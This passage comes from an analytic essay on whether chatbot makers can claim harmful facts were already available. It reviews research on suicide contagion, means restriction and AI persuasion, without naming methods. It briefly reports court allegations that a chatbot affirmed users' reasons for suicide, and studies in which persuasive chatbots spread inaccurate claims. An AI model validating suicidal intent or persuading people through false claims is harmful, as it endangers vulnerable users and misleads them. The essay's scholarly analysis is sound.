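| Protective | At least one helpful element, such as hope or sources of help, and no suicide or attempt | 355 | Fell |
| Neither | Everything else | 3,130 | Changed little |

The researchers had predicted this pattern, but the evidence is weaker than 6,367 articles would suggest. The newspapers published these articles over four years, or about 30 a week, so the analysis counts the same deaths many times, although the model treats each article as an independent event. An average week had about 14 harmful articles and fewer than 2 protective ones, so most protective articles probably appeared alongside harmful ones. Hawley and colleagues could not tell whether anyone who died had read any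 of them. The differences also grew by the fourth week, when most people would expect an old news story to have lost its influence. The researchers accept that this could be chance.

How the researchers sorted the articles is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to cite the study against the availability defense. They had not coded narrative directly, so they inferred it from each article's content. An article about a celebrity's suicide counted as harmful however sensitively it was written. An article about anyone else's suicide counted as harmful only if it mentioned the method, which is a factual detail rather than a matter of framing. The protective articles contained no suicidal act. The study therefore compares stories about different events rather than different tellings of the same event, and its results could come from the facts, the framing or both.

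### Trials of recovery stories

In a randomized trial, the researchers decide who sees the story, so they know who was exposed. They can't use deaths as the outcome in a small trial, so they ask people about suicidal thoughts and intentions.

Braun, Till and colleagues (2021) recruited 299 people aged 14 to 19 in Vienna for *Effects of suicide prevention videos developed by and targeting adolescents*. Half watched a video of under five minutes in which a 17-year-old boy describes a suicidal crisis and how he got help from a teacher, friends and professionals. The other half watched the same boy talk about nutrition and keeping fit. The main outcome was the score on a questionnaire about reasons for living, which ran from 1 to 6, with higher scores meaning more suicidal thinking.

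Right after the video, the first group scored 0.09 points lower than the comparison group. This small effect was no longer statistically significant four weeks later. Willingness to seek professional help rose slightly and was still higher after four weeks. Approving attitudes toward suicide were also still lower then. The video briefly made viewers' mood a little worse. Three-quarters of the participants were female, and Braun and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone sought help.

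A trial with psychiatric patients had a more worrying result. Niederkrotenthaler, Baumgartner and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of media stories featuring coping with suicidal crises on psychiatric patients*, randomized 172 patients in Vienna, nearly all in the hospital. One group read a newspaper interview with someone who had come close to an attempt, called a crisis line and recovered. The other read about a citizens' campaign to rebuild a railway line. Both articles mentioned the crisis line.

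The 99 patients with affective disorders, such as depression, had slightly fewer suicidal thoughts than the comparison group a week later. Immediately after reading, the 73 patients with other diagnoses had slightly more. The paper reports that increase inconsistently, since the interval in its abstract excludes zero but its discussion describes the result as just short of statistical significance. In the whole sample, the interview lowered mood and made people more willing to call a helpline, but both effects were brief. The groups were small, so the difference between diagnoses may not replicate. Still, it suggests that a hopeful, well-meant story can help some vulnerable people and harm others.

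Both trials compared a recovery story with a story about something else, so they can't separate the effect of the recovery story's content from the effect of how it was told. Newer work is moving toward people at higher risk. In *A "Papageno" Story Interview Suicide Prevention Intervention for Young Adults* (2025), Harness, Gardner and colleagues showed filmed recovery interviews to young adults who had thought about suicide in the past month. The study was a pilot without a control group, meant to find out whether viewers considered the films acceptable.

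### A series and a song

The most public dispute in this field is about *13 Reasons Why*, a 2017 Netflix drama about a 17-year-old girl's suicide. Its first season ignored several recommendations for portraying suicide, including not to show the act graphically, according to *Investigating Viewership of Season 3 of "13 Reasons Why"*. Jeffrey Bridge and colleagues reported that suicides among 10- to 17-year-olds in the United States rose after the show's release, with the clearest increase among boys.

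Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*, removed the existing upward trend in youth suicide from the same data. Suicides among boys rose in April, just after the show came out, but they had risen just as much in March, before its release. Suicides among girls rose slightly in April, but the increase could have been chance. Romer had expected any contagion to be stronger among girls, since the main character is a girl.

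Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Comment*, replied that boys might identify with the character's distress too. By Romer's account, they also argued that advertising for the show could have had an effect before its release. Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the effects of "13 Reasons Why"*, answered that contagion researchers wouldn't expect a promotional campaign to have as much effect as the show itself. The timing seems to be a serious problem for the original finding. *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality* (2023), a review of 27 articles about the series, lists harms such as more hospital admissions and benefits such as less stigma and more willingness to seek help, but concludes that the methods are too weak to show that the series caused any of them.

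The rapper Logic's song "1-800-273-8255" is a more hopeful case. Its title was the number of the US suicide crisis line, which people there can now reach by dialing 988. Hawley and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which calls to the line increased greatly after the song, and suicides fell during the periods when people discussed it most on social media.

The number had been public for years, so if the song led people to call, repeating public information changed what they did, presumably because many would not have looked it up at that moment. The song also follows a caller from despair to wanting to live, so the story may explain much of any effect. Either way, a company that believes its chatbot helps people by giving them a crisis number can't also assume that repeating public information never makes a difference.

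### Why a story might have this effect

Researchers most often mention identification as an explanation. People may imitate someone they admire, such as a film star, or someone who resembles them in age, sex or circumstances. The larger rise after entertainers' deaths fits this, and so does the Korean finding that men and women each reacted more strongly to the death of a celebrity of their own sex. In the adolescent trial, part of the video's benefit seemed to come through identification with the boy. *Determining the effects of films with suicidal content* (Till, Strauss and colleagues, 2015) describes a laboratory study in which suicidal tendencies rose among more vulnerable viewers of a film that ended in suicide, particularly if they identified with the character who died.

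A related explanation is that frequent coverage normalizes suicide, making it seem like an accepted way to deal with trouble. The near-zero result for general reporting counts somewhat against this, because normalization shouldn't depend on the coverage being about a celebrity. In social learning theory, people pick up behavior by watching what others do and what happens to them. This might explain why a story of recovery helps, since viewers see that asking for help worked. Population studies can't separate these mechanisms, and more than one may affect the same reader.

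All of them suggest that coverage can affect whether someone wants to die. Mohiyeddini (2026) takes a different view in *When severe violence becomes a script*, a paper about killings by people with psychosis. The paper builds on the criminologist Ray Surette's view that offenders take instructions from the media more than they take motives. On that view, publicity mostly shapes how a person carries out an act they were already moving toward.

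Suicide does not seem to work the same way, because the total number of suicides seems to rise after celebrity deaths. If coverage changed only how people die and not how many, the harm would be largely informational and the availability defense would cover more of it. Mohiyeddini treats suicide as the best-established case of imitation, so the two views may both be right about different kinds of act.

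### From a newspaper to a chatbot that replies

The media research undermines one inference behind the availability defense, which is that repeating something is harmless because everyone already knows it. It can't show how much harm or good a chatbot does. Mohiyeddini treats suicide studies as only analogical evidence about other violence, because the outcome, exposure and people all differ. With chatbots, the outcome can also be suicide, but the exposure is very different.

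A user can't identify with a chatbot the way a reader identifies with an actor, because a chatbot has no life story unless it is playing a character. But the user doesn't need someone to identify with, because the conversation is already about them. A newspaper can make suicide seem common, but it can't respond to a particular reader's reasons for wanting to die. A chatbot can tell a user that those reasons make sense, and some families allege in court that one did.

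A chatbot's reply can also protect someone. The newspaper interview in the psychiatric trial had one version for men and one for women, but neither could change if it was making a patient worse. A chatbot could detect that a story was upsetting someone, stop, and ask whether they were safe. Whether it does depends on how its maker trained it, which the media studies don't cover.

The usual research method also works badly for chatbots. Researchers can detect the effect of a celebrity's death because millions of people hear about it on the same day. In Korea, the roughly 70 additional deaths came within ten days. Spread evenly over a year, the same number of deaths would raise the daily count by about half a percent, too little to notice. People talk to chatbots privately and at different times, so a steady suicide rate would not show that chatbots are safe, and a rising rate could have other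 causes.

Comparing chatbot users with non-users can also mislead. Most readers come across news of a celebrity's death without looking for it, but someone who discusses suicide with a chatbot has usually raised the subject themselves and was probably at higher risk before the conversation started. Writing about violent stories, Mohiyeddini similarly argues that vulnerability affects what people seek out as well as how they react to it.

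For individual cases, Mohiyeddini proposes looking for a dated change after the exposure that is specific to the story and that the person's earlier state doesn't easily explain. Researchers who study newspaper coverage can almost never do this, because they don't know who read what. A chat log records both sides of the conversation in order, so an investigator could check whether a user had a reason or a plan before the chatbot mentioned it. That would be better evidence of influence on one person than any of the population studies can offer, although it still wouldn't show what the person would have done without the chatbot.

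## Whether public knowledge is knowledge within reach

The availability defense is strongest when a fact alone does the harm. Even then, the company has to show that the person would have obtained the fact anyway, and usually it can show only that the fact was public. Research on suicide methods helps measure the difference between a fact being public and a person obtaining it. Some studies examine methods that were rare for years and then spread quickly, and others examine what people did when a familiar method became harder to use.

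### Cognitive availability

*Suicide prevention by limiting access to methods* (Florentine and Crane, 2010) distinguishes physical access to a method from its cognitive availability, or how readily it comes to mind. Someone can know that their town has a night bus and still pay for a taxi because they didn't think of the bus.

*The leading methods of suicide in Taiwan, 2002-2008* (2010) cites Florentine and Crane's example of a method that had spread in parts of East Asia but was still very rare in Western countries, although people there also had physical access to it. News reports may explain the difference. Thomas, Chang and Gunnell describe the reverse case, in which newspapers in one city adopted guidelines against reporting methods and deaths by one well-known method fell by 80 percent over the next six months. Residents still knew the method existed, but they were reading about it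 less.

The concept of cognitive availability is still imprecise. Jones, Quayle and colleagues (2024) interviewed 20 British adults who had been preoccupied by the suicide of someone close to them for *Understanding the influence of suicide bereavement on the cognitive availability of suicide*. Twelve said that suicide had come to seem more of an option, and twelve, including some of the same people, said that the loss had made them determined to avoid it. Everyone who discussed methods felt averse to the one their relative or friend had used. So a method can be prominent in someone's mind and still repel them. Jones and colleagues add that nobody has yet developed a validated measure of cognitive availability, which makes the concept easy to invoke after the fact.

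In a large online survey, Marzano and colleagues (2021), in *Patterns and motivations for method choices in suicidal thoughts and behaviour*, also found that the methods people had considered were often not the ones they went on to use. Cognitive availability, or how easily a method comes to mind, seemed to matter more for thoughts, and physical access more for attempts. Clary (2024), in *A step forward in conceptualizing psychological closeness distance to suicide*, describes newer research suggesting that feeling psychologically close to a method may be linked to attempts as well.

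### When a new method spreads

In *Suicide epidemics*, Thomas, Chang and Gunnell (2011) studied three periods in which a rare suicide method became common. They reported overall suicide rates separately for men and women. These rates generally rose, by 23 to 71 percent, but one group's rate fell by nearly half.

| Period | Group | Change in deaths by the new method | Change in deaths by other methods | Change in all suicides |
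|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1919–1935 | Men | +7.4 | −0.9 | +6.5 (+29%) |
| 1919–1935 | Women | +3.6 | +0.5 | +4.1 (+61%) |
| 1975–1992 | Men | +3.7 | −0.9 | +2.8 (+23%) |
| 1975–1992 | Women | +0.4 | −3.9 | −3.5 (−46%) |
| 1999–2006 | Men | +10.9 | +3.1 | +14.0 (+71%) |
| 1999–2006 | Women | +3.7 | +1.3 | +5.0 (+52%) |

The changes are in deaths per 100,000 people. If everyone who took up a new method would otherwise have died by another, deaths by other methods should have fallen by as much as deaths by the new method rose. Among men, they fell by only about an eighth as much in the earliest period and about a quarter as much in the middle period.

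The total for the middle period is also misleading. The overall rate stayed at 9.6 per 100,000 because women's deaths fell while men's rose, and the two trends happened to cancel out. For both sexes together, deaths by the new method rose by 2.3 per 100,000 and deaths by other methods fell by 2.3. These figures resemble perfect substitution, the term researchers use when people replace one method with another, but most of the fall in other methods was among women, who hardly used the new one. Their deaths were falling for some other reason.

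The 71 percent rise is weaker evidence than it looks. The suicide rate in that country had been climbing since 1992, seven years before the new method began to spread, and it didn't climb noticeably faster afterward. Thomas and colleagues couldn't tell whether the method added deaths or replaced deaths that would have happened anyway. They think replacement is less likely, because deaths by other methods had leveled off two years before the new method appeared. They didn't adjust for unemployment or other economic conditions.

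To estimate the toll roughly, they assumed that 30 percent of the deaths by new methods would not otherwise have happened, which gives 205 to 312 deaths a year. This concedes a lot to the availability defense, since it implies that the other 70 percent would have happened anyway. But they took the 30 percent from the fall in a country's total suicides after an earlier restriction, so it doesn't measure how many people switch methods.

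Chang, Chen and colleagues (2014) tracked one new suicide method across five countries in East and Southeast Asia. In two of them, the overall suicide rate rose along with deaths by the method. In a third, the overall rate rose among women, but men seem to have switched from other methods, because their deaths by those methods fell. In the other two, where fewer people used the new method, the researchers found no related rise in the overall rate.

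Physical access doesn't seem to explain the spread, since Chang and colleagues found no sign that access had increased quickly in any of the five places. News coverage explains it better. The first widely publicized death was in 1998, and deaths by the method began to rise nearby the next year. They rose next in two places where many people could read the same newspapers, and then, two or more years later, in the two countries with different languages. An economic crisis hit the region at about the same time, but a recession would probably not raise deaths by only one method.

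This is good evidence that facts can do harm long after they first become available. Anyone in those countries could have used the method years earlier, but hardly anyone did until the news brought it to their attention. It's less clear whether the reports taught readers something new or reminded them of something they half knew, and the same report could do both.

### Information on the internet

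If publicity can spread a method, websites might too. Paul, Mergl and Hegerl (2017), in *Has information on suicide methods provided via the Internet negatively impacted suicide rates?*, studied one category of methods in Germany, where annual deaths from these methods rose from 184 in 2007 to 537 in 2015. They compared yearly deaths in eight age and sex groups with how often people in Germany searched Google for seven terms.

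Searches for one term related to the category rose and fell with the deaths, with correlations from 0.75 to 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match. Searches for "depression", a word that contains no information about methods, correlated about as strongly, from 0.68 to 0.99. Searches for suicide methods in general tended to be lower in years with more deaths, in all eight groups. Searches for another term, which named a particular method in the category, did not correlate significantly with deaths in any group.

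With only nine yearly figures, almost any two things that grew steadily over the period would be closely correlated. Paul and colleagues call the links inconsistent and say their design can't support a causal conclusion. They don't know whether the searches came before the deaths, or whether anyone who died had searched. The study also can't really answer the question in its title, because it measured what people looked for, not what websites told them.

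Research on individuals is more informative, though there is less of it. Paul and colleagues cite interviews with people who had survived an attempt by a newly spreading method, and 87 percent of them said the media had influenced their choice. Chang and colleagues cite an English study in which more than a third of the people who died by such a method had found information about it online. A company could fairly say that the information was within reach of those people, but the study doesn't show how many others at similar risk never looked, or looked and gave up.

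### How many people switch

Someone could accept all this and still object that a person who didn't know of one method would have used another. Researchers can test this objection when a government or a site owner makes a method harder to use, by checking whether other deaths rise to replace the ones prevented. They can't follow individuals who didn't die and ask what they did instead, so they have to infer switching from changes in death rates.

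Lim, Buckley and colleagues (2021) reviewed 62 studies of national restrictions in 26 countries. Across the 29 restrictions with suitable data, deaths by the restricted method fell by a median of 1.18 per 100,000 people, while deaths by other methods changed by a median of −0.09. If everyone had switched methods, deaths by other methods should have risen by about as much as deaths by the restricted method fell.

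Lim and colleagues also tested whether larger falls in the restricted method went with larger rises in other methods, and found no significant association. The test is weaker than it looks because it uses the change in other methods to predict the fall in the restricted one, and other methods rise and fall for many unrelated reasons. That noise would pull the fitted slope toward zero even if many people were switching.

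The results also varied a lot between countries. One reform, which 14 countries introduced over several decades, reduced deaths by the restricted method in all 13 with usable figures. Deaths by other methods then rose in eight, fell in two and showed no clear change in three. In one country, deaths by the restricted method fell by about 1.4 per 100,000 while the total suicide rate rose by about 2.1. Switching to other methods can't explain all of that rise, because even if everybody had switched, the total would only have stayed the same. Something else was raising the suicide rate, and it would have made switching look more common than it was.

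Where a leading method of suicide was restricted, total suicides usually fell. *Reducing a Suicidal Person's Access to Lethal Means of Suicide* (Barber and Miller, 2014) reports a fall of about 30 percent in the United Kingdom. In Sri Lanka, the total fell by half. *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* reports some switching to another method there too, but the increase was small compared with the overall fall. Barber and Miller report that nonfatal attempts in Sri Lanka didn't decline, so people seem to have survived attempts that would once have killed them, rather than making fewer attempts.

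Restrictions at single sites give the clearest evidence on both sides. *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots* (2013) describes a site where deaths rose when officials removed a restriction and fell when they restored it, while the city's total by that method did not change, apparently because people went elsewhere. But an Australian study of another site (2023) found that after a restriction, deaths at the site stopped and deaths by the same method across the region were 65 percent lower than expected.

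*Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025), the newest overview, covers 20 reviews and 179 individual studies and concludes that the amount of switching depends on the type of restriction. In one of those reviews, deaths fell by 86 percent at restricted sites and rose by 44 percent at others nearby, which Lim and colleagues report as a net fall of 28 percent. Steeg and colleagues rated 12 of the 20 reviews as critically low in quality, often because the reviewers hadn't registered a plan in advance or listed the studies they had excluded.

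There is therefore no single percentage of people who switch. *Means restriction for suicide prevention* (2012) probably still has the best summary, which is that some people look for another method but many do not, and that those who do tend to use one less likely to kill them. An unchanged national suicide rate is also weak evidence that everyone switched because, as Barber and Miller note, restricting a method that accounts for few suicides can save lives without visibly changing that rate.

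Timing may explain why so many people don't switch. Barber and Miller cite a survey in which about 30 percent of people who had seriously considered suicide in the past year said the suicidal period had lasted less than an hour. About nine in ten people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide. An obstacle that lasts only as long as the crisis can therefore prevent a suicide rather than only delay it.

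Barber and Miller also describe an institution with about 28 suicides a year that restricted its members' access to one method on weekends. Its suicide rate then fell by 40 percent. Weekend deaths by that method dropped, while weekday suicides and deaths by other methods did not change significantly. The numbers are small, but members knew as much about the method on weekends as on weekdays.

### What "available" has to mean

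A company that calls a fact available could mean that it exists somewhere, that a person who looked could find it, that this person had already found it, or that this person would have had it in mind during the crisis. An investigator of the Florida case could check with a search engine, but that would establish only that the fact can be found. The defense holds only if the person would have had the fact in mind during the crisis without the chatbot, because otherwise the chatbot may have supplied it. In the worked example of people stopping a medicine, using this stricter meaning would lower *a*, the share who would have had the fact without the chatbot, even if the fact had been online for years.

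Sometimes the company can meet that standard. Someone who asks a chatbot about a particular method already has it in mind, and may have read about it. The defense is much weaker if the chatbot mentioned the method first, or brought it up again after the conversation had moved on.

The research on restrictions mostly concerns physical access, and people kept their knowledge of the method throughout, so it doesn't apply directly to chatbots. This partly helps the company, because if physical access matters most once someone decides to act, one more source of a familiar fact may add little risk. But the same research makes it harder to dismiss a refusal as only a minute's delay, since a short delay can matter a great deal to a person in crisis. None of these researchers tested whether a chatbot that offers help instead of the fact delays people the way a physical restriction does.

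## Experiments on persuasion: facts, framing and tailoring

Information can change what people want as well as tell them how to do what they already want to do, so a company that uses the availability defense also has to explain persuasion. In experiments on politics, where researchers have done most of this work, tailoring a message to what the chatbot knows about the person has added little to its persuasive effect. Critics of the defense often assume that chatbots persuade by tailoring, which would be a problem for the defense because no web page addresses one particular reader. But chatbots seem to change opinions mostly by making a lot of factual claims. At first sight that helps the defense, because many of those claims are public.

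### How researchers measure persuasion

In a typical experiment, participants rate how much they agree with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assign each person either to a chatbot that argues for the statement or to a control group, which usually chats with an AI about something unrelated. Afterward everyone rates the statement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, in percentage points.

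Suppose both groups start at an average of 40 on a proposal to raise bus fares. If the people who talked to the persuasive chatbot finish at 50 and the control group finishes at 41, the effect is 9 points. Everyone might have moved by 9 points, or a few people by much more, so a 9-point effect doesn't mean that 9 percent of people changed sides.

This design compares persuasion with no persuasion. It is a good test of whether a chatbot can change minds, but it probably overstates the difference chatbots make in ordinary life, where people also hear arguments from newspapers, friends and campaigns.

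### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

The largest study of this kind, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in December 2025. It collected 76,977 responses from adults in the United Kingdom, who discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers varied the model's size, training and instructions, and the information it had about the participant.

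| Change | Effect without it (points) | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training (projected) | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Post-training for persuasion, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Post-training for persuasion, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Personalization | 8.5 | 0.4 |

Post-training is further training that adapts a model after its main training. In the version that worked best, a second model scored a dozen or more possible replies by how persuasive it predicted they would be, and the chatbot sent the highest-scoring one. Post-training increased persuasion by as much as 51 percent, while instructions increased it by up to 27 percent.

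The researchers tried three kinds of personalization. In the simplest, the model received the participant's first rating and a written explanation of it. The other two also used nine details such as age, gender and party, either to train the model or to select its replies. None added more than a point. The average gain was 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64), a small effect that the sample was large enough to detect.

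Of the eight sets of instructions, the one telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best. Two techniques from research on human persuasion did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. One was moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's values. The other was deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about the other person's experiences and listens without judging.

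Hackenburg and colleagues then measured claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in each conversation. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information and fewer than 10 otherwise.

The link is less certain than that figure suggests. The average correlation between claim density and persuasion was 0.77, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99. An earlier preprint by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) reported 0.76, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99. Both intervals include almost no relationship and an almost perfect one, probably because there were only eight sets of instructions. The researchers also randomized the instructions rather than the number of claims, and a chatbot told to be informative may change its tone and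 structure too. Still, claim density and persuasion also rose together when the researchers varied the training as well as the instructions. Claim density accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasion across all the conditions they tested, and 75 percent among commercial models.

The more persuasive chatbots were also less accurate. Overall, 81 percent of claims were accurate, but GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78 to 62 percent when it was instructed to use information. With every feature set for maximum persuasion, chatbots moved opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. These chatbots made 22.5 claims per conversation on average, of which nearly seven (30 percent) were inaccurate.

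The false claims don't seem to explain the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the study's senior authors, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A model that has to produce 25 claims in nine minutes may run short of true ones.

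### A contest with debaters and canvassers

If making more claims is more persuasive, humans should be at a disadvantage because they type more slowly than an AI. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

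The human persuaders included crowd workers, the best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, 19 professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more.

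The researchers then let 43 of the debaters train against the AI. The debaters could read its instructions, study their own old conversations and see what the AI would have written at any point. After two four-hour sessions, they made about 50% more factual claims, but their gain in persuasion was too small to distinguish from chance, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

Slowing the AI down and shortening its replies worked better. The unrestricted AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

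This fits the claim-density explanation but doesn't prove it, because shorter replies also leave less room for everything else. Participants rated the slower AI about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, and about 7 points lower for how well they felt it understood them. So the restriction seems to have removed mostly information, along with some of whatever makes people feel understood.

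Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89 percent of the differences in persuasion. The number of accurate claims explained only 75 percent, which suggests that claims persuaded people whether or not they were accurate. Participants were also bad at noticing inaccuracy, as the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with their feeling that their partner had lied or made things up.

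Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The study also doesn't show how well a chatbot that relied on tailoring would have done, because every AI in the experiments on opinions had instructions to supply information.

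### Taking the facts away

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested the role of facts more directly by telling some chatbots not to use any. Their experiments covered the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Each participant talked with a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates.

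The American experiment had 2,306 participants, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). A chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her. Reports differ on the reverse effect. Polskie Radio, citing the co-author Gabriela Czarnek, gives 2.3 points for the chatbot that supported Donald Trump, while 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* gives 1.51.

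In Canada and Poland, the researchers compared different instructions for the chatbots. Each figure below is the gap, in points, between people who talked to opposing chatbots, so each chatbot accounts for about half of it.

| Country | Usual instructions | No facts | No personalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 10.0 | 4.2 | Not tested |
| Poland | 9.9 | 2.2 | 8.4 |

Without facts, the chatbots lost more than half their effect in Canada and more than three-quarters in Poland. The chatbot that argued for Karol Nawrocki without facts even moved his supporters 3.3 points toward his opponent.

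Without personalization, the gap in Poland shrank by only 1.6 points, which could easily be chance. But the interval runs from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 2.9, so tailoring could still have had a moderate effect. Tailoring may also matter more for getting people to vote than for changing their minds. Supporters of Rafał Trzaskowski said they were more likely to vote after talking to a chatbot on his side, and this effect disappeared without personalization. But Nawrocki's supporters didn't show this pattern, and the researchers made many comparisons, so the effect could be chance.

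The case for facts faces one serious challenge, from *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026). The researchers point out that forbidding a model to use facts may make it worse at arguing in general, so they instead gave half of their chatbots the information instructions from the *Science* study and told the other half simply to persuade. Across 19,145 participants, the information instructions had no overall advantage. They seemed to help Claude and Grok a little, but GPT-5 raised the share of people who took its side by 11.0 percentage points with them and by 20.4 points without them.

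Chen and colleagues also had a model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasion strategies. Citing sources and numbers had no association with persuasion. Suggesting a concrete step, such as calling a representative, had the strongest. The researchers warn that this may not be cause and effect, and a chatbot might well suggest a next step only after the person has started to agree. Still, this conflicting result should count for something because it comes from a separate group, while several researchers worked on more than one of the other studies, including Rand, who co-wrote both the *Science* paper and the election paper. Facts probably explain much of a chatbot's political persuasiveness, though how much seems to depend on the model.

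Conversations about conspiracy theories show how public facts can have new effects. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that talking with a chatbot durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites a review of nine trials in which belief fell by 0.45 standard deviations on average. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and 0.45 is a large effect for a single conversation.) That average alone doesn't show whether the facts were necessary. But rebuttals of famous conspiracy theories have been online for years, and a chatbot can answer the particular reasons a believer gives. Chatbots have also persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs, in a 2026 study cited by Hackenburg and colleagues.

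### The evidence for tailoring

The most cited result on tailoring comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, in which people debated either GPT-4 or another human. When GPT-4 had demographic information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than a human in roughly two-thirds of trials, according to *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025). Because that figure compares a tailored AI with a human, some of the advantage may not come from tailoring.

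An earlier paper, *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, reports that readers found AI-written political messages more persuasive when the messages matched their ideology, and were willing to donate more to the politician who used them. A reader who was one standard deviation more liberal offered about $2 more, out of $100, to a politician who used liberal rather than conservative messages. But people may rate a message as persuasive without changing their minds, so *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats the two as separate outcomes.

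*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) measured real donations in two studies. Personalized appeals raised more than generic ones in only one study, and appeals tailored to someone else did worse than generic ones in both. Tailoring can therefore backfire when a chatbot guesses wrong about someone.

By contrast, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that messages customized to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The much larger *Science* study found only a very small gain from personalization. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) identified only one study that explicitly used personalization, so the evidence on either side was thin until recently.

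In a Google DeepMind trial closer to everyday advice, *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationship problems with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some chatbots remembered earlier conversations, some had a summary of a long survey about the person, and the rest had neither. People's views of the chatbot's competence, usefulness and closeness to them changed mostly with repeated use, not with personalization, but personalization affected their attitudes toward seeking advice and sharing information. The trial doesn't measure persuasion, because the chatbots weren't arguing for anything.

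These results suggest that tailoring is not the main cause of AI persuasion in politics. But the political experiments mostly test a narrow kind of tailoring, in which the model gets a short profile before the conversation starts. A chatbot without a profile still responds to what the person writes. The *Science* study found that adding a profile to this produced a small gain, which doesn't show that responding to the person is unimportant. Age and party affiliation are also of little use in predicting what might persuade a woman to leave her husband. A chatbot that she has talked to for months could have a great deal of information about that.

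### From opinions to actions

Serious harm usually comes from what people do, but most of the evidence on persuasion with facts measures changes in opinion. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots try to persuade 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses, and to give money to the organizations behind them. The chatbots raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

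In the second experiment, instructing the chatbot to give information about the issue changed opinions the most but increased signing the least, by 16.2 points. Combining all the strategies, including appeals to emotion and requests for small commitments, increased signing by 23.7 points. Across versions of the chatbot, the effect on opinions had almost no correlation with the effect on signing.

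These correlations rest on 15 versions in one experiment and 8 in the other, so they could miss a real link. Even the least effective strategy also worked well, trailing the best by only 7.5 points. Still, the chatbots changed behavior mainly among people who already supported the cause. Someone who already half wants to quit a job or stop taking a medicine is in a similar position, and might need only a push rather than new facts. If that pattern holds for harmful decisions, facts could matter less for the acts that worry people than for the opinions researchers usually measure.

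It may not hold, because signing a petition takes very little effort. Facts of the right kind can also lead people to act. In the last experiment of the contest with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues told an AI to explain concretely what a donation to Save the Children would achieve. The AI raised donations by 21.3 percent of a £1 bonus compared with a control conversation, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years raised them by 6.6 percent. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

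### Compared with a leaflet, a video or a person

These results depend heavily on the baseline, as they did in the invented example of the 10,000 patients. In the table below, the figures for written messages and human persuaders come from Hackenburg and colleagues' *Science* study and the later contest with experts. Chen and colleagues tested the campaign video.

| Alternative to the chatbot | Effect of the alternative (points) | Extra effect of the chatbot (points) |
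|---|---|---|
| 200-word message by GPT-4o | 6.1 | 2.9 |
| 200-word message by GPT-4.5 | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Campaign video about immigration | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| Ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The video row shows the share of people who agreed with a policy, and the other rows show average agreement, so figures can be compared only within a row.

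A short written message had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation with the same model. This is one of the better results for the availability defense, because a 200-word message is much like a leaflet or an opinion column. The remaining third could come from the chatbot's replies to the person or from the extra claims that a longer exchange allows. Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from interaction, but the *Science* study was far larger.

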